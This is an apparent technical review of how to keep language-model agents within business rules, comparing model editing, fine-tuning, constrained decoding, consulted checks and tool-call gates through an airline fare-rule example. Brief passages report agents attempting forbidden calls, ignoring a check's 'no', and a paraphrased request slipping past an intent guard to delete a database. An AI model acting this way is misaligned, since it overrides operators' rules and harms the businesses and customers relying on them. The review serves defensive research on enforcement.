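*CounterMoral* (published in March 2026, from research completed in 2024) compares three editing methods with two kinds of fine-tuning. GPT-4 wrote 300 cases for each of four ethical frameworks. In one of them, the action is "cheating on an exam", the usual judgement is "dishonesty" and the edit replaces it with "creativity". The researchers chose odd judgements on purpose, since models already give the usual ones. After each edit to GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, they tested the edited prompt, ten versions that reworded the action (such as "bending the rules during an exam") and ten that reworded only the verb. The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

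| | Edited prompt | Reworded action | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer fine-tuning (FT-L) | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that editing generally outperforms fine-tuning but still falls short of LoRA. LoRA is itself a form of fine-tuning, so the table suggests that editing beat a poor version of fine-tuning and lost to a good one. LoRA's lead over IKE on reworded actions is small, and IKE scored higher on judgements about an action's consequences, at 0.93 to 0.86. The two best editing methods here, IKE and SERAC, don't change the model's weights.

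ROME probably did badly on reworded actions because the rewording leaves out the phrase that supplied its key, just as a customer's request may never mention "basic economy". It did somewhat better with a larger model, scoring 0.47 on reworded actions with Llama 2 7B and 0.30 with GPT2-XL in a smaller test with 30 cases per framework. MEMIT scored 0.26 after making 300 edits at once, about the same as ROME after one.

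We can conclude little from the locality results. The usual measure gave every method the same score, so the researchers switched to the average change in the probability of a word on unrelated prompts. This was below 0.003 for all five methods, but that may only mean that the probabilities had little room to change. All these scores measure how the model labels an action, which may not affect what it does.

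LoRA also weakens the argument that edits are easier to revise. A developer can remove a LoRA correction or swap in another, as the researchers point out, so an airline could keep one for each version of its policy.

### One fact at a time, or all of them together

Weak fine-tuning baselines like the one in *CounterMoral* have long been common in editing research. Papers have often tested some form of fine-tuning and reported that it performed terribly, without looking into why. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual implementation causes the poor results.

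Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole training set several times. Each pass is an epoch, and each update averages over a small group of examples, or mini-batch. In the editing papers that Yang and colleagues examined, the model was instead trained on one fact until it had memorised it, then on the next, without returning to earlier facts. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training and the ordinary kind breadth-first. They suspected that later facts were overwriting earlier ones in depth-first training.

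To test this, they made 1,000 edits from the question-answering set zsRE to Llama 3 8B Instruct, changing only the order of training and still updating on one example at a time. With FT-M, which trains part of the feed-forward network on the full answer, edit success rose from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent. With AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, it rose from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent. They also tracked five groups of 200 facts during depth-first training, and success on each group started high, then fell as training moved on to the next. So LoRA's excellent results in *CounterMoral*, where each test involved one edit, wouldn't last through a long series of separate updates.

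FT-L, the baseline in *CounterMoral*, scored zero on Llama 3 in either order. It learns only from the last token of each answer and limits how much the weights can change. These restrictions presumably explain why it did badly in *CounterMoral* even on the prompts it was trained on.

Correcting the order did not prevent all the damage. The unedited Llama 3 averaged 57.3 per cent on five tests of general ability, but only 39.3 per cent after breadth-first FT-M. Mini-batches recovered much of the loss, though edits succeeded slightly less often on reworded prompts. Yang and colleagues then looked for the best place to train. They tried 160 places, five in each of Llama 3's 32 layers, and the model learned the facts almost perfectly at nearly all of them. This casts some doubt on the theory behind ROME, which depends on finding the layer where the model stores a fact. Training early layers gave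 the best results on reworded prompts, while training late layers best preserved general ability. For Llama 3 they chose W in layer 22.

They call the resulting method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline, and compared it with six editing methods on three models and three datasets, with 3,000 edits each time. The models had to write out their answers. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on zsRE:

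| | Edit success (%) | Rewordings (%) | General ability (%) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 0.6 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 0.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.3 |

LocFT-BF had the highest edit success in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.7 percentage points. AlphaEdit did much worse on Mistral 7B (3.3 per cent success) and Qwen2.5-7B (2.7 per cent) than on the third model. At their respective speeds, 3,000 edits take about 14 minutes with LocFT-BF and about ten hours with AlphaEdit, which also weakens the claim that editing needs less computation. Neither time includes preparation, such as the search through 160 places.

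LocFT-BF also scaled further than its rivals. When Yang and colleagues made up to 100,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the edits succeeded and the models kept their general ability, though success on reworded prompts declined. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, general ability dropped sharply beyond 20,000 edits. On Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times the usual size for such experiments, 99.3 per cent of 1,000 edits succeeded and general ability fell by only one point. The edits worked on reworded prompts 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter version, perhaps because Yang and colleagues didn't search the larger model for the best layer to edit.

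LocFT-BF did less well on the rewordings in CounterFact, which are the original prompts with irrelevant text in front. It scored 33.2 per cent on Llama 3, behind AlphaEdit at 39.9 and MEMIT at 48.5, and only 11.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit include random prefixes in their training. Yang and colleagues suggest doing the same for LocFT-BF, which seems likely to help. Customers' messages often begin with irrelevant text, so the airline would need its edits to work on such prompts.

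The comparison may also be unfair, because LocFT-BF goes over the whole set of facts many times, which isn't possible if edits arrive one by one and the developer discards each after use. Yang and colleagues reply that real updates rarely arrive that way. This is true of the airline, which has its whole policy in writing and can keep every past example. When a fare rule changes, the airline can replace the outdated examples and train again on the full set.

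The experiment's omissions are more serious for rules. All the edits were to facts, and Yang and colleagues replaced the usual locality test with tests of general ability, including exam questions, translation and school maths. A model could pass these and still give the edited answer to other questions about the same subject, as models edited with ROME did on EVOKE.

One could also object that LocFT-BF is itself an editing method, since it changes a single matrix to alter particular answers. DINM trains a single matrix too. The results are therefore stronger evidence against calculating changes with a formula, such as MEMIT's or AlphaEdit's, than against making small, targeted changes. Plain gradient descent on the same kind of matrix works better and faster than those formulas.

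### Copying an expert's judgement

A fact has one right answer for the model to learn, but many company rules require judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's reason for a refund is good enough. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as a particular expert would. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry had scored proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and market size. For each expert, Lin and colleagues compared plain prompting, prompting with a few scored examples, LoRA and AlphaEdit. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

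On average, LoRA matched 33.3 per cent of the scores, AlphaEdit 29.4, prompting with examples 27.1 and plain prompting 16.1. AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five of the nine experts, but by less than two points for four of them and by 4.9 for the fifth. With 438 test proposals shared among nine experts, such small differences mean little. LoRA led by 5.8, 11.7 and 25.6 points for three of the other four experts. The largest of these gaps was 45.9 per cent for LoRA against 20.3 for AlphaEdit.

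Lin and colleagues conclude that editing suits small adjustments, and that fine-tuning works better when an expert's judgement is far from what the model would have said. Their figures support this only in part. If we measure distance by how often the unedited model already agreed with the expert, fine-tuning with LoRA beat editing with AlphaEdit for the two most distant experts. But LoRA also did better for the two closest, by 11.7 points for one of them. For the other, AlphaEdit left accuracy unchanged at 33.8 per cent, and prompting with a few examples beat both methods, at 41.8 per cent.

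The comparison may even overstate how well editing works. When Lin and colleagues averaged over all nine experts after each edit, accuracy rose from 16.1 to 21.7 per cent with the first edit, peaked at 25.4 after six, and then fluctuated. The individual results average 29.4 per cent, higher than accuracy reached after any number of edits, so they probably use a different number of edits for each expert, perhaps whichever worked best. A single edit raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8.0 points, depending on which example they used.

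Most of these edits described the expert only by background and experience. Lin and colleagues also tried adding the criteria that each expert claimed to use, which was the closest the study came to writing a rule into a model. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, in one case from 31.7 to 18.3 per cent, and rose for one. Adding the expert's reasoning on sample proposals didn't help either.

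They suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and that the criteria, collected after the scoring, may be partly rationalisation. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same. The ban on changing basic-economy flights is much easier to apply consistently, since it is written down and a booking record settles most cases. A refund rule that depends on whether the customer has a good excuse requires judgement more like the experts', so a developer should expect a few well-chosen decisions to teach the model more than the wording of the rule would.

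## How can tool use hold a model to a rule?

The assistant can change a booking only through a tool call, so the airline can apply its rule at any step between the customer's message and the changed booking, usually without altering the model's weights.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer with a basic-economy ticket for Monday asks to fly on Tuesday. The model's context contains the policy, the conversation and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a schema that specifies its arguments and their types. The arguments for `update_reservation_flights` are a reservation number, a cabin, a list of flights with dates, and a payment method.

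To look up the booking, the model writes a call to a lookup tool with the reservation number as the argument. The call is only text in an agreed format. The surrounding software recognises the format, queries the database, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The context now shows that the cabin is basic economy, so the model should decline the change. If it writes a call to `update_reservation_flights` instead, the software executes that call too and moves the ticket to Tuesday.

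The airline could put the rule in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. It could restrict the arguments while the model is writing them, or give the model a checking tool and ask it to use the tool before making any change. It could also check every call before it reaches the booking tool and block those that break the rule, or require a staff member to approve the call.

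### Advice in the description

A tool's description is the easiest of these to change. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes an agent called CUGA that applies rules at several points in its work. One kind of rule, a Tool Guide, adds text to a tool's description while the agent is running. The airline might use one to add "for basic-economy bookings, use this only to change the cabin". Another kind, a Playbook, inserts step-by-step instructions into the system prompt when a request matches it.

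The researchers tested CUGA on 26 back-office tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Averaged over three runs, the success rate was 46.2 per cent with no policies, 71.8 per cent with two and 78.2 per cent with five. One of the five policies put warnings on 19 unreliable tools, but the agent still sometimes called one of these tools on two of the tasks.

According to the paper's appendix, all five policies were Playbooks or Tool Guides, which added text to the context and could not block anything. So the gain shows that well-timed instructions help a model finish its work, but we can learn little from it about enforcement. The appendix also matches the policies to particular failures on the same 26 tasks, so new tasks would probably show a smaller gain.

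### Restricting what the model can write

Schema-constrained decoding acts while the model is writing the call. Software turns the schema into a grammar, and before each new token it works out which tokens could continue a valid call. It then removes all the others. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) the model's probability for token t, the sampler uses

$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} & \text{if } t \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

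The set A changes as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of an object with a single numeric field named "value". An opening brace is valid at the start, but not once the model has written `{"val`.

OpenAI's announcement also compares training with prevention. On the company's own benchmark for following complicated schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 scored below 40 per cent. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to follow such schemas, scored 93 per cent, and 100 per cent with constrained decoding added. Training had removed most of the errors, and constrained decoding removed the rest because it gives invalid tokens a probability of exactly zero.

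Even with this guarantee, the output can break the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens halfway through. OpenAI also supported only part of the schema language. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six constrained-decoding systems on nearly 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. The best system could handle twice as many as the worst. Some systems accepted a schema and then failed to produce valid output, for instance because they ran out of time. A developer therefore has to check that the chosen system enforces every feature the schema uses.

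More recent results agree with OpenAI's. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five open-weight models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks each. Without constraints, two Llama models each produced valid output on 11 tasks, two other models on 13, and Qwen3-4B on all 14. With constraints, all five models produced valid output on every task.

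### Form, truth and permission

A valid call can still contain the wrong information or break the policy. Suppose the correct date is Tuesday, 21 May 2024, and the booking tool requires it in the form 2024-05-21. When the model reaches the date, it gives "Tuesday" a probability of 60 per cent, 2024-05-21 30 per cent and 2024-05-22 10 per cent. (For simplicity, treat each as one token.) The grammar removes "Tuesday", and the formula rescales the other two to 75 and 25 per cent. The model now always writes a well-formed date, but a quarter of the time it's the wrong day. If the ticket is basic economy, both dates break the rule, but the grammar allows them because it doesn't refer to the fare.

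Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a case of the first problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had to turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar calls. All the calls were valid, whether the prompt merely asked for the right format or the software enforced it, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 per cent to 48.0 per cent with enforcement. In one incorrect call, the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes.

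The result may be less general than it looks. Of the 104 incorrect calls under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration, which suggests a quirk in how the model filled in that field. In Ray's wider tests, one of the three small models gave more correct answers under constraints, and Geng and colleagues measured improvements of up to 4 per cent on their tasks. But an operator who counted only valid calls would have missed the loss.

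Larger models also make errors in valid output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from documents and transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the schema 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 79.8 per cent of its values exactly matched the correct ones. The scoring is strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American", so the share of harmful errors is presumably smaller.

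The model should not call the booking tool at all for the Monday passenger, and constraints can make a model worse at declining to call a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters 200 requests that none of the ten listed tools could serve. A grammar limited the answer to the ten tool names and "None". This clearly lowered the share of correct "None" answers compared with free answers in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. For the 4-billion-parameter model in English, the share fell from 57.0 to 48.2 per cent. On requests that did need a tool, the grammar helped the models choose the right one.

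*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off and suggests that a list of permitted names makes a model more likely to name a tool. An airline that uses constrained decoding should therefore let the model answer in ordinary text, and apply the grammar only after the model starts a tool call.

A developer can write some permissions into a schema. In OpenAI's sample tool for querying a database, the only permitted table name is "orders", so the model can't query the customers table. The airline could also have software look up the booking before the model runs. For a basic-economy ticket, the software would supply a version of `update_reservation_flights` that accepts only the existing flights, which still allows a cabin change. This would work only because the software has checked the fare class itself, so it is in effect a gate that acts before the model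 writes the call.

### A check that the model consults

A developer can also send a model's draft to a checking tool and give the verdict back to the model. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer to a prompt, receives a critique based on a tool's output, and writes a new answer with the prompt, draft and critique all in its context. The cycle repeats until the answer passes or the process reaches a set limit on rounds.

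To reduce toxic language, Gou and colleagues used Perspective API, an online service that scores text for insults, profanity and similar faults. The critique was a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model could revise up to four times, and stopped early if the score fell below 10 per cent. They tested this on 1,000 prompts with 25 continuations each, and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 50 per cent. In a comparison run, the model judged its own drafts. The percentages were:

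| | No revision | Revised with the scorer | Revised on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 21.0 | 4.5 | 22.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.2 | 4.0 | 22.3 |

These models are long out of date, and current ones may judge their own drafts better. The scorer clearly made the difference, but it both guided the revisions and graded the results, so human readers might have found less improvement. Toxic text also got through because the loop stops after four revisions and returns the last draft, whatever its score.

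### Checks during reasoning

Current reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer or act, so a check can run earlier. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) have a strong language model (Claude Opus 4.7) read the policy in advance and write a small program, called a verifier, for each rule. One verifier for a retail shop checks that the refund for a cancelled order goes to the original payment method.

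While the agent works, interwhen extracts the values that the verifiers need, either by parsing a tool call or by prompting a separate copy of a model to find them in the reasoning. Each verifier returns true, false or unknown. If one returns false, interwhen discards what the agent has written since that point, inserts an explanation of the error and lets the agent continue. After five failed corrections, interwhen returns "No solution". The checks normally run in parallel with the agent, so they hardly slow it down. But interwhen holds any tool call that would change data until the verifiers have finished, so for these calls it works as a gate that also gives feedback.

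Bhat and colleagues tested it on the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench with Qwen3-30B. In one version the agent had all the customer's information from the start, and in the other it had to talk to a simulated customer. Task success, averaged over four attempts, was:

| | Information given (%) | Simulated customer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No verifiers | 32.2 | 24.6 |
| Verifiers from the policy | 42.1 | 41.2 |
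| Plus verifiers from past runs | 71.1 | – |
| Plus verifiers from the task prompt | 87.7 | 55.3 |

The paper's abstract reports the jump from 32 to 87 per cent, but most of that gain came from verifiers that don't enforce the written policy. For example, the policy lets the agent add at most 2 gigabytes of data, but the benchmark expected exactly 2, so the researchers added a check for exactly 2. The verifiers from the task prompt check whether the agent has made all the tool calls that the task needs. Both are sensible ways to improve an agent, but the gains of 10 and 17 points from the policy alone are more relevant to an airline that wants its written rules obeyed. Even these are gains in task success, and the change in how often the agent breaks the rules could be quite different.

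Verifiers that depend on the agent's own text can also lack a value they need. They then return unknown, and interwhen intervenes only when a verifier returns false. If the airline's agent tried to change a flight without looking up the booking, the fare class would appear nowhere in its text. A verifier for the basic-economy rule would presumably return unknown, and the call would go through. A gate that reads the fare class from the database wouldn't have this problem.

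The benefit of feedback also depends on what the model does with it. Bhat and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which every step either complies with the policy or doesn't. Let δ be the chance that a compliant step leads to a non-compliant one, and γ the chance that the agent recovers by itself. In the long run, a share γ/(γ + δ) of steps will be compliant. Now add a verifier that catches a fraction β of the bad steps and never raises a false alarm, and let φ be the chance that the agent corrects a step after feedback. The chance of recovery becomes

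$$b = \beta\varphi + (1-\beta)\gamma,$$

and the compliant share becomes b/(b + δ). With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the agent complies 80 per cent of the time without a verifier. With β = 0.9 and φ = 0.8, this rises to about 94 per cent. If the agent corrects itself only half as often (φ = 0.4), it drops to 88 per cent, and even a verifier that catches every bad step would bring it only to 89. Beyond a certain point, then, a better checker hardly helps an agent that ignores it.

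### The same check as a gate

Suppose the airline writes a short function that takes a reservation number, reads the fare class from the database and returns yes or no. The function is a consulted check if the airline lists it among the model's tools and asks the model to call it before changing any flight. It is a gate if the booking software runs it on every call to `update_reservation_flights` and executes the call only if the function returns yes.

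If the model is supposed to consult the function before acting, the check can fail even if the function's code is perfect, because the model may never call it. The CRITIC results don't measure this risk, since the researchers' software always called the scorer. But Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls even when the system prompt told them to verify authorisation first. The model might also check one reservation and then change another.

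Models can also misread the result of a check. On a set of arithmetic word problems, Gou and colleagues let text-davinci-003 run its own programs and revise them after seeing the output. Its accuracy fell from 84.0 to 80.7 per cent because it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. When they let it revise only the wrong answers, accuracy rose to 91.0 per cent.

A model can use a tool to check whether a rule allows an action, interpret the "no" correctly and go ahead anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a model calls the check 95 per cent of the time, interprets the result correctly 98 per cent of the time and follows it 97 per cent of the time. All three steps would go right in only about 90 per cent of cases. This is why a check that the model has to consult is better at improving its work than at enforcing a prohibition.

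A gate removes all three risks because the software, rather than the model, acts on the verdict. The gate can still send the model the reason for a refusal, so the model can explain the rule to the customer or offer a cabin upgrade. The gate is only as reliable as the function inside it, which may be ordinary program code, as it is here, or a second language model that judges the call.

Gates on tool calls also avoid the problem of wording, a major problem for edits. Shlomov and colleagues show this in a demonstration of CUGA. When a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, an Intent Guard compares the request with a list of forbidden ones and blocks it before the agent receives it. They then suppose that an attacker's paraphrase gets past the guard and the agent writes code to delete a database. A second safeguard finds the dangerous tool in the code and pauses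 until a person approves. Similarly, customers can ask to fly home a day later in many ways, but if `update_reservation_flights` is the only tool that changes flights, every successful request has to end in a call to it.

Human approval is a gate in which a person makes the decision. It differs from the "yes" that the airline's policy requires from the customer, who can agree to a change but can't authorise an exception to the fare rules. Shlomov and colleagues demonstrate human approval but don't measure how often reviewers make mistakes, and people who approve hundreds of similar calls a day may well stop reading them. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 requests a day would also take about 83 hours of staff time a day. That time is better spent on cases that need judgement, such as some refund requests, than on rules that a program can check.

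## How well does program code that checks every tool call work?

Most of the evidence on how well gates work comes from τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark that supplied the airline example.

### How τ²-bench scores an agent

The experiments below draw on 278 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for a retail shop and 114 for a telephone company. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy in its prompt. The airline agent has 14 tools, six of which can change the database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the state that correct handling would have produced.

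A forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the agent fails the task. But if an agent makes the right change without asking the customer to confirm it, the agent breaks the policy and still passes. Task success is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent follows the rules, and the studies below count breaches separately.

In the results below, pass^k is again the chance that k attempts all succeed. If an agent completes a task in four of five attempts, its pass^1 is 80 per cent. Six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 60 per cent. Its pass^5 is zero because one of the five attempts failed.

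### The fare rule as a gate

Let r be the reservation named in a call to `update_reservation_flights`, F(r) its current flights and F′ the flights that the call asks for. A gate for the fare rule could block the call when

$$\text{cabin}(r) = \text{basic economy} \quad \text{and} \quad F' \neq F(r).$$

This stops the Monday passenger from moving to Tuesday, and it lets through a cabin upgrade that keeps the same flights.

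Even with this version, a passenger can use the loophole in the policy by paying to upgrade to economy and then changing flights. After the upgrade, the database lists the booking as economy, so the gate allows the change. If the airline wants to forbid this, the gate must also check whether the booking was ever basic economy.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the gate can't find the fare class. *NOMOS* distinguishes prohibitions, which block a call while some condition is true, from preconditions, which block a call until some condition is true. When the fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition stops it. NOMOS treats the fare rule as a prohibition and takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages. As with interwhen's verifiers, the rule would presumably not stop a change to a booking that the agent had never looked up, though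 a separate rule would still require the customer's confirmation.

### From a written policy to code

According to *NOMOS*, the four gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote by hand raised GPT-4o-mini's average success on the airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. But somebody has to write every gate and update it whenever the policy changes, so several groups have a language model draft the rules. These groups differ mainly in how they check the draft.

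In ToolGuard, a system by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), a language model writes a guard function for each tool and revises it until it passes tests based on model-written examples of permitted and forbidden calls. The researchers then score the finished guards on another 61 tests, written by hand. Programmers normally check code with tests, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the model misreads the fare rule as a ban on cabin upgrades, it may well write a guard that blocks them and a test that checks that they are blocked.

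It's unclear whether these guards can check the confirmation rule. Kang and colleagues write that the guards receive no chat history, so they can't tell whether the customer has said yes, but *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the same system as able to use the conversation.

Winston and colleagues (2026) translate a policy, with human guidance, into constraints for a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver runs on every call. This approach would suit the airline's payment rule, which allows at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards per booking. A few lines of ordinary code could also check that rule, so a solver is probably worth using only when many conditions interact.

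A proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a policy function together with a contract for it. The model first lists the ambiguities in the request, and either a user or another module resolves them. Automatic tests then catch the simpler errors. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove the statement

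$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function p runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ will hold afterwards. For the fare rule, $C_{\text{pre}}$ might require a valid fare class and two lists of flights. $C_{\text{post}}$ would then require the answer "deny" whenever the fare is basic economy and the lists differ. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

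The proof shows that the function fulfils its contract, but a language model wrote the contract too. VeriGuard also uses a language model at run time to fill in the function's arguments from the agent's data. If that model enters "economy" for a basic-economy booking, the function will allow the change, as the contract requires.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the policy in Lean, a programming language in which one can also state and prove theorems. Their rules come in three kinds: permits, requirements and prohibitions. Let c stand for the proposed call together with the relevant facts from the database and the history of earlier events. LeanGuard's decision D is then

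$$D(c) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{ErrorFree}(c).$$

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every check runs without an error. A missing fare class counts as an error, so LeanGuard would reject the call where NOMOS might let it through. Rules can also refer to the past, such as whether something was true at the previous event or has ever been true. A developer could use such rules to close the upgrade loophole.

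The soundness theorem guarantees that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy according to a separate mathematical definition of the rule language. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so individual calls need no proof. The theorem rules out evaluator errors, such as miscounting a time window, but it can't show that the Lean rules mean the same as the English policy. A language model drafted the 45 Lean rules for the three τ²-bench businesses, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

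### Rules that lock everyone out

*NOMOS*, a preprint of October 2026 from the company Corners, does without proofs and solvers. It asks what actually goes wrong when a language model turns a policy into rules and software enforces them as written. Its compiler works in four passes:

1. Parse splits the policy into clauses.
2. Extract has a language model propose rules for each clause. The model picks a condition from a fixed list, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`, and names the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times.
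3. Resolve checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A majority vote over the five attempts then removes unstable proposals.
4. Materialize writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

Only the second pass uses a language model. A person has to prepare the list of conditions, 34 for the three businesses, and two tables. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition uses.

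The retail policy shows why the third pass matters. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation, by looking up an email address or a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Resolve compares the tools that a rule guards with the tools that satisfy its condition, and removes any overlap from the guarded list. Here it removed the two lookup tools and kept the rest of the rule.

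The airline compilation had different faults. Some proposed rules required a login, although the airline has no login tool. Others required the customer's "yes" before the agent could look up a flight's status. Structural faults like these affected 29 of the 79 airline proposals and 7 of the 53 retail proposals. After repairing rules, removing duplicates and voting, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

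The researchers also tried a fresh set of proposals without the checks. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work at all. The checks are still needed with a better model. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

A rule can pass its tests and still be wrong. Under the telephone company's policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced the reverse, a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rule over conversations recorded without a gate. In the conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay takes little effort and needs no new tests, but it flags only rules that refuse at least 90 per cent of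 such calls, so it will miss a rule that is wrong less often.

Resolve also examines rules one at a time, so it can pass two rules that block each other because each restricts the tool needed to satisfy the other. Before an agent runs any of its plan, *Soteria* (2026) checks that the whole plan cannot get stuck.

### Fewer breaches and fewer actions

To test the compiled rules, the researchers used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model as both agent and customer, with five attempts at each airline task and four at each retail task. They counted breaches with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a gate will always look perfect by its own rules. These are the results for calls that could change the database:

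| | Calls executed | Breaches | Breach rate (%) | Breaches per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3 | 0.94 |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8 | 0.41 |
| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9 | 0.09 |

With the gate, the airline agent executed only a third as many calls, because the gate refused 226 attempts. In the retail tests, breaches fell by nearly four fifths while the number of calls hardly changed, so doing less can't explain the improvement there. Average task success rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent for the airline and fell from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent for retail, but chance could explain both differences. The airline's gain in pass^3, from 23.0 to 37.0 per cent, was statistically significant.

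However, the airline tasks favour a strict gate. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, and the same ten rules. Success rose from 22.8 to 46.8 per cent, or 117 of 250 conversations. The agent executed only 28 calls that changed anything, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the successful conversations. In many airline tasks, the right outcome is evidently to leave the booking alone. The benchmark therefore tests prohibitions well, but it is a weaker test of whether an agent can still complete a complicated booking when a gate checks its calls.

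A breach rate of 2.6 per cent also adds up over a day's work. If each call had an independent 2.6 per cent chance of breaking the policy, the chance of at least one breach in ten calls would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.026)^{10} \approx 0.23,$$

or about 23 per cent. With only three breaches in the sample, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.9 to 7.3 per cent, which would put the chance over ten calls between 9 and 53 per cent.

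Breaches that get past a gate probably share a cause, though. All three in the airline tests involved the same clause, on baggage charges, which the compiled rules didn't cover. An airline could remove these errors by adding that rule, which is seldom possible with the scattered mistakes of a model that follows a prompt. The airline would then depend on its own tests to find the next gap.

### What counts as a "yes"

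The rule that the customer must confirm each action accounted for 61 per cent of the refused airline calls and 84 per cent of the refused retail calls. If the agent lists two changes and the customer answers "yes" once, *NOMOS* counts that "yes" only for the first change, though someone else might reasonably apply it to both.

The results depend heavily on whether one "yes" covers the whole list. If it does, the airline's breach rate without a gate is 36.8 per cent instead of 66.3, and the rate with the gate is still 2.6. The gate lowers the shop's rate from 13.6 to 5.3 per cent. On this looser reading, the gate still greatly reduces breaches, but the share of shop conversations that succeed without any breach rises only from 47.1 to 47.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 41.0 to 47.8 on the strict reading.

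The strict reading can also frustrate a customer. In one airline conversation, the customer agreed to a booking, but the first call failed because some data was in the wrong format. The gate blocked the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the customer's "yes". The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human. The researchers defend this by arguing that a second attempt may differ from what the customer approved. A gate could instead compare the two calls and accept the retry if the details are the same and the first call changed nothing.

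The researchers had the same problem when they checked their breach counts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of the calls, and it agreed with their hand-written rules only about half the time, which is no better than chance for this sample. There were 77 disagreements over the clauses that the rules covered. The researchers traced 43 of them to the meaning of the confirmation clause and 30 to factual errors by Claude. In three cases the hand-written rules had missed a real breach, so the researchers added two rules and recalculated.

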